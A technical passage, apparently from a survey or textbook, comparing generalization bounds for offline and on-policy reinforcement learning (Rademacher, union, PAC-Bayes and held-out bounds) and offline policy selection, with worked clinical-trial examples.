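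The last source of looseness is the supremum over the policy class. With 1,000 patients, the learner picks BA instead of AA in about 20% of datasets and practically never picks AB or BB. Its regret averages 0.4, while the theorem's bound is 17.1. Dropping AB and BB from the class would lower the complexity term from 2.8 to 1.9, but an analyst doesn't know in advance which policies to drop. Yin and colleagues' result for policies near the estimated optimum avoids some of this looseness in Markov problems.

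The regret bound also adds the error of the best policy's estimate to that of the chosen policy's, although the errors of similar policies largely cancel when one estimate is subtracted from the other. Suppose a coin toss decides the only treatment for each of n patients, every reward is 1, and two policies treat 99% of patients alike. Each policy's estimate has a standard deviation of 1/√n, but the difference between the estimates has a standard deviation of only 0.2/√n.

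### The trial with 1,000 patients

The simplest alternative to the Rademacher theorem is a union bound, which divides δ among the policies and bounds each one separately. With N policies and errors in two directions, Bernstein's inequality gives policy π the width

√(2σ²(π) L/n) + BL/(3n), with L = ln(2N/δ)

where σ²(π) is the variance of one patient's contribution. For AA, L is 5.1 and the width is 6.0 + 0.3 = 6.3. The table compares limits on the worst-case deviation, all with δ = 0.05.

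| Quantity | Size |
|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the AA estimate | 1.9 |
| Worst-case deviation, 95th percentile | 3.7 |
| Bernstein's inequality for AA alone | 5.3 |
| Bernstein's inequality, union over four policies | 6.3 |
| Hoeffding's inequality, union over four policies | 8.4 |
| Main theorem, exact Rademacher average | 9.9 |
| Main theorem, Massart's lemma | 14.0 |
| The same with absolute values inside the average | 14.8 |
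| Main theorem, contraction and Massart's lemma for match indicators | 17.5 |
| Data-based version, exact empirical average | 24.2 |

The width is 6.3 if the analyst knows the variance. Estimating the variance from the same patients, with the usual empirical Bernstein inequality, raises the width to about 8.6. Either union bound is still narrower than the main theorem's bound with an exact Rademacher average.

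With 1,000 patients, under Bernstein's inequality, AA's estimate is at most 6.3 too low and AB's is at most 2.1 too high. These errors add up to less than the gap of 10 between the two values, so the learner does not pick AB. The same check rules out BB. The learner therefore picks AA or BA with at least 95% probability, which the main theorem guarantees only with about 2,900 patients.

Rademacher averages help when a class contains very many similar policies. For cut-off rules on one blood test and 1,000 patients, the exact average for match indicators was 0.025, and the theorem limits the error in the matching rate to 0.092. A union bound over 1,001 cut-offs fixed in advance gives 0.073. The union bound widens as cut-offs are added because it does not use the similarity between neighbouring cut-offs, which treat almost everyone alike, but it exceeds the Rademacher bound only beyond about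 650,000 cut-offs.

### Classes with more parameters than trajectories

Neural network policies usually have far more parameters than the log has trajectories. *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) bounds the Rademacher average for such a policy by a constant times β√(m/n), where m is the number of parameters and n the number of training episodes. The learner in this paper generates its own episodes, so the bound contains no importance weights. The analysis separates the environment's random noise from the policy's choices, as PEGASUS does.

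The factor β measures how sharply the total reward responds to the parameters. It contains a sum over stages, which grows exponentially with the number of stages if small changes in the state grow from each stage to the next. With 128 stages and 10% growth per stage, the sum is about 22 million.

Their simulation used 128 training episodes of length 128 and policies of different sizes. The gap in the table is the difference between training and test reward, averaged over 100 runs.

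| Parameters | √(m/n) | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| 65,600 | 23 | 0.20 |
| 131,300 | 32 | 0.18 |
| 263,200 | 45 | 0.21 |
| 583,400 | 68 | 0.34 |
| 1.1 million | 93 | 0.42 |

The bound's absolute size depends on β, so it is fairer to compare how much the bound and the gap grow with network size. From the smallest network to the largest, the bound quadruples and the gap doubles. A weight-based measure of the policies' sensitivity tracked the gap even less closely. When Wang and colleagues made the policies smoother, this measure fell by a factor of 67, while the gap fell by 15%. They acknowledge that their bound does not explain why very large policies generalise.

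Learning from logged data with a large policy class can produce a poor policy. *Offline Contextual Bandits with Overparameterized Models* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2020) studies single decisions and classes that can fit every record exactly. Suppose a coin toss gives each patient A or B, and the reward is 1 under A and 0.6 under B. Because every reward is positive, the policy in such a class with the highest importance-weighted estimate repeats every logged treatment, so it gives B to about half the patients. This is called propensity overfitting. New coin tosses for the same patients would produce a different policy, even though A is better for everyone.

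Brandfonbrener and colleagues call such an objective action-unstable. With two actions, they prove a lower limit on the regret on the logged histories. The limit is the minimum logging probability times an average over patients, in which each patient's reward gap is multiplied by the probability that the objective is unstable for that patient. In the example, the objective is unstable for everyone, the minimum logging probability is 0.5 and the average reward gap is 0.4, so the limit is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, the same regret as choosing by coin toss. For a nearest-neighbour policy, which copies the decision for the most similar logged patient, they construct problems where regret stays at half the reward range even with unlimited data.

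Subtracting 0.8 from every reward would fix the example, because A would then always score above zero and B below. But if some patients had rewards of 5 and 4.6, no single constant would work for everyone.

Learning to predict rewards avoids the problem, because the correct prediction for a patient is the same whichever treatment the coin flip assigned. The regret of choosing the action with the highest predicted reward is at most 2/√c times the root mean square prediction error, where c is the minimum logging probability. If c = 0.5 and the root mean square error is 0.1, the bound is 0.28. The question then becomes how accurate the regression is. Very large models often predict well, but proofs of this need assumptions about the true reward function.

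The experiments support this. With 100 simulated records and networks 512 units wide, the extra regret from seeing only the logged actions' rewards was large for importance-weighted learning and essentially zero for reward prediction. On an image dataset with ten possible actions, reward prediction again did best. Importance weighting matched it under one of the two logging policies, but only after the rewards were shifted so that the correct label's was positive and all others were negative. Such a shift is possible with these classification rewards but not with most medical outcomes. Brandfonbrener and colleagues caution that importance weighting may still do better when some actions are missing from the log, when there is hidden confounding, or when the classes are small and misspecified.

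With both importance weighting and reward prediction, the class is rich enough to make a Rademacher bound useless. The importance-weighting learner does fail, but the reward-prediction learner succeeds even though the bound doesn't guarantee it.

### Can a smaller class rescue the bound?

One could restrict the supremum to the functions that the learning algorithm is likely to produce. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, show that the bound can still be too loose to explain generalization. Their simplest example is a linear classifier, which is equivalent to a policy that makes a single decision when the reward of every action is visible.

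Each example has a label of +1 or −1, a few coordinates that carry the signal, and D coordinates of pure noise. The classifier starts from zero weights and takes one gradient step on n examples. Multiply each score by the correct label, so that a positive number means a correct answer:

- **A training example** scores about 36. The signal contributes 4, and the example's own noise, now stored in the weights, contributes 32.
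- **A new example** scores 4 plus a random amount with standard deviation 32√(n/D). If D = 1,024n, that is 1, and the classifier gets fewer than one in 10,000 wrong.
- **A training example with its noise reversed** scores 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets every one of them wrong.

The dataset of reversed examples is as likely as the original. A uniform bound may fail on a small fraction of datasets, but they must be the same datasets for every classifier. It must therefore hold for some classifier on the reversed version of its own training set, where the true error is almost 0 and the measured error is 1. Nagarajan and Kolter prove that the tightest possible two-sided uniform bound here is at least 1 − ε, although the gap between test and training error is at most ε.

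They note that a purely one-sided bound would escape the theorem. A learner worried about optimism needs only a limit on overestimates, but 2 Radₙ(Π) limits overestimates and underestimates alike, so it can never be smaller than the larger of the two averages. A Rademacher bound is therefore useless in both directions in this example.

Their experiments with real images support the same conclusion. For five-layer networks trained on handwritten digits one example at a time, test error fell like n^(−0.43). Two bounds based on the size of the weights, including the spectrally normalised one described earlier, grew like n^0.68 because the weights moved further from their starting point with more data. The bounds behaved better with larger training batches, and Nagarajan and Kolter do not rule out that uniform convergence works for networks trained with an explicit penalty on their weights.

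Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, reply that the learned predictor ĥ need not belong to a simple class if a similar predictor Q does. Writing L for the true loss and L̂ for the loss on the training data, they split the gap into three parts:

E[L(ĥ) − L̂(ĥ)] = E[L(ĥ) − L(Q)] + E[L(Q) − L̂(Q)] + E[L̂(Q) − L̂(ĥ)]

"In Defense of Uniform Convergence" studies linear regression with more variables than examples. It compares the learned predictor ĥ with Q, the predictor that the same algorithm would learn if the outcomes contained no noise. No class likely to contain ĥ has a small uniform error, but the class containing Q does, under conditions on the variables. Uniform convergence can therefore bound the gap between Q's risk and its training error, but other arguments must bound the rest of ĥ's risk. After a correction, the resulting risk bound essentially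 matches an earlier one, so the paper shows that uniform convergence can explain part of the result but does not improve the bound.

*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that uniform convergence can be necessary for a class to be learnable on every distribution and still fail to explain how well one algorithm generalizes on one distribution.

### Bounds that come close to measured performance

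The tightest recent bounds for large policies use PAC-Bayes arguments, in which the complexity penalty depends on the learned policy. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, apply a PAC-Bayes bound to language models trained on tasks where a program can check each answer, for example by running tests on code. They reject VC and Rademacher measures for such models because these measures grow with the number of parameters and often give trivial bounds.

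Their prior gives a model update a probability that halves with each bit needed to describe it. For rewards between 0 and 1, n training questions and k sampled answers per question, an update of C bits has an expected reward no lower than the measured one minus

(1 + 1/√k) × √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ))/(2n))

With 10,000 questions and many answers to each, the bound's error term is 0.064 for a 100-bit update. For an update of a million 16-bit numbers it would be 23.5, which is useless because the reward cannot exceed 1. The bound still holds when the model chooses words at random, because the proof treats the random numbers as drawn separately from the model, much as PEGASUS does.

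The update therefore has to be compressed without losing much accuracy. Zhu and colleagues first train a large update in the usual way, then train a second model with very few adjustable numbers to imitate it, and finally round those numbers. The penalty in the bound depends only on the final update, not on the search that found it. The compressed models kept 84–97% of the original performance. Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was within 6–11% of the compressed models' measured accuracy and 9–51% above that of the untrained model.

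This is easier than learning from a log because each model answers the questions itself, so there are no importance weights, and because the reward has a range of 1. The guarantee covers the compressed model, not the larger one it imitates. In simulated robot control, where the learner again collects its own data, *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (2025) also reports a certified lower limit that stays close to the measured return.

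PAC-Bayes bounds limit an error averaged over a distribution of policies. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* explains how to turn this into a bound for one randomised policy when the weights are linear in the policy's action probabilities. Plain importance weights are linear in this sense, but clipping them after dividing by the logging policy's probability breaks the linearity.

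Zhu and colleagues also give a version of the bound for questions that were not used to choose the model. It has no penalty for the model's description, only a Hoeffding term. With 1,000 such questions and δ = 0.05, that term is 0.039 for a one-sided bound, regardless of the model's size.

### Testing on held-out trajectories

An analyst can search for a policy on one part of the logged trajectories and estimate its value on the rest. Given the first part, the chosen policy is fixed, so its estimate on the second part is unbiased and an inequality for a single policy applies. The resulting bound does not depend on the richness of the policy class.

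Suppose the analyst holds out half the data. To leading order, Bernstein's inequality gives the chosen policy a width of √(2σ² ln(2/δ)/(n/2)). A union bound over N policies on all the data gives √(2σ² ln(2N/δ)/n). The held-out width is smaller when

2 ln(2/δ) < ln(2N/δ), which means (2/δ)² < 2N/δ, or N > 2/δ

With δ = 0.05, testing on half the data gives a tighter bound once the class has more than 40 policies. If only overestimates matter, the threshold is 1/δ, or 20. If errors in both directions matter and a share f of the data is held out, the threshold is (2/δ)^(1/f − 1) policies.

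| Share held out | Number of policies beyond which testing gives the narrower interval |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 40 |
| 1/3 | 1,600 |
| 1/4 | 64,000 |
| 1/10 | 2.6 × 10¹⁴ |

For 1,000 trajectories and a class of VC dimension 5, Sauer's lemma allows about 5 × 10¹³ patterns. Testing one policy on a held-out set of slightly more than a tenth of the data would give the same width as a union bound over that many policies on all the data. The trial has only four policies, so holding out half the patients gives a wider bound. Testing AA on 500 patients gives a width of 7.6, compared with 6.3 for the union bound on all 1,000.

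Splitting the data makes the learned policy worse on average. Learning from half the data multiplies a regret bound of order n^(−1/2) by 1.41. In the trial, the learner picks BA over AA in 28% of datasets, up from 20%, and average regret rises from 0.40 to 0.56. However, the split removes the optimism of the winning estimate, which averages 0.7 with all 1,000 patients. Retraining on all the data after the test will often give a better policy, but the interval then no longer applies to the policy in use. Cross-fitting keeps every trajectory available for learning but does not remove the optimism of the final choice.

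New trials of the finished policy are better still, because they need no importance weights. In *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates*, Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues (2025) run a trained robot controller for a few evaluation episodes. They split the results into portions and build a PAC-Bayes bound on each, using what they learned from the previous portion as the prior. The bounds are tighter with more portions and for more skilled controllers.

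The bounds build on an inequality that uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the measured and true averages. If a controller fails in 5 of 100 independent episodes, this inequality gives an upper bound of about 12% on the failure rate with 95% confidence, while Hoeffding's inequality gives 17%.

Estimating a policy's value from held-out trajectories in a log still requires importance weights. Suppose a log has 10,000 trajectories, each with ten decisions made by coin toss. Half the log then contains about five trajectories that match a given deterministic policy on all ten decisions. If every trajectory has a total reward of 1, the importance-weighted estimate from that half has a standard deviation of 0.45.

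### Using the same test data again

The single-policy guarantee requires that the held-out data played no part in choosing the policy. If an analyst tests several policies and reports the best, the held-out data has helped choose it. For example, if 100 policies have the same true value and independent, normally distributed test errors, the best test score exceeds the true value by 2.5 standard deviations of the test error on average.

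A union bound corrects for this if the analyst fixes the k policies before looking at any scores. With k = 10, L rises from ln(2/0.05) = 3.7 to 6.0, and the leading term of the width grows by 27%.

More often, each score influences the next policy the analyst tries. If each test returns only a yes or no, such as whether the new policy beats the previous best, ten tests can lead the analyst to at most 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 different policies. A union bound over all of them makes L 10.6 and the width 70% larger than for a single test. If the analyst sees exact scores, each test has far more possible results, so the number of possible policies grows much faster. Reporting coarse results therefore allows more tests on the same data, and keeping part of the log untouched for a final test avoids the problem altogether.

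### Choosing among finished policies

Offline reinforcement learning usually produces a short list of candidate policies, such as the results of one algorithm with different settings, and the analyst must pick one without trying any of them. Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023) prove in *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* that, in the worst case, picking the best candidate is no easier than estimating the value of each.

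The proof uses a selection method to measure a policy's value. It adds a decision at the start of the process, where one action gives a known reward r and ends the process, and the other continues into the original process under the policy being evaluated. The method's choice between them shows whether the policy's value is above or below r, within the method's margin of error. If values lie between 0 and 1, the search starts at r = 0.5, moves to 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the choice, and continues in the same way. Seven choices narrow the value to an interval of width 1/128, plus the margin. A method that could select with little data could therefore also evaluate with little data.

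The exponential lower bounds for evaluation thus also apply to selection. With K actions and T stages, some problems require on the order of K^(T−1)/ε² trajectories, up to logarithmic factors. Picking the policy with the highest importance-weighted estimate under uniform logging comes within a factor of about K of this. The printed upper bound is linear in the largest total reward, but the variance in the proof implies that this reward should be squared. Selection is as hard as evaluation only in the worst case. If all the candidates have the same value, any choice is correct, however hard that value is to estimate.

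With extra assumptions, an analyst can select among candidate policies with less data. Fitted Q-evaluation works if the log covers every candidate policy and the function class is complete for each one. Liu and colleagues' alternative, IBES, picks the candidate value function with the smallest Bellman error, which it estimates with a second function class, as the minimax method does. Its error bound contains the Rademacher average of that second class plus a term in √(ln N/n) for N candidates. Each regression in IBES has fixed targets, so the analyst can use held-out data to choose the size of the second class. Fitted Q-evaluation has no equally simple check on its function class.

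IBES also needs the log to cover an optimal policy, and it needs a candidate value function close to the optimal one. For example, a function equal to 100 times the optimal values picks the right action every time, but its Bellman error is very large. In small control tasks, IBES often did better than fitted Q-evaluation when there was little data. Fitted Q-evaluation had low regret when the data covered all the candidates well. Shortlisting ten candidates with fitted Q-evaluation and then choosing among them with IBES worked consistently well.

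Results on larger problems were much less encouraging. Liu and colleagues took a million recorded steps from each of two Atari games, trained candidate policies on half the data and used the other half to choose among them. Neither method consistently beat picking a candidate at random. The split kept the selection data separate from training, but the data still had few records of actions that the logging policies rarely took. Liu and colleagues add that most papers on offline learning report results for settings tuned by running the policies in the real environment, which an analyst with only a log cannot do.
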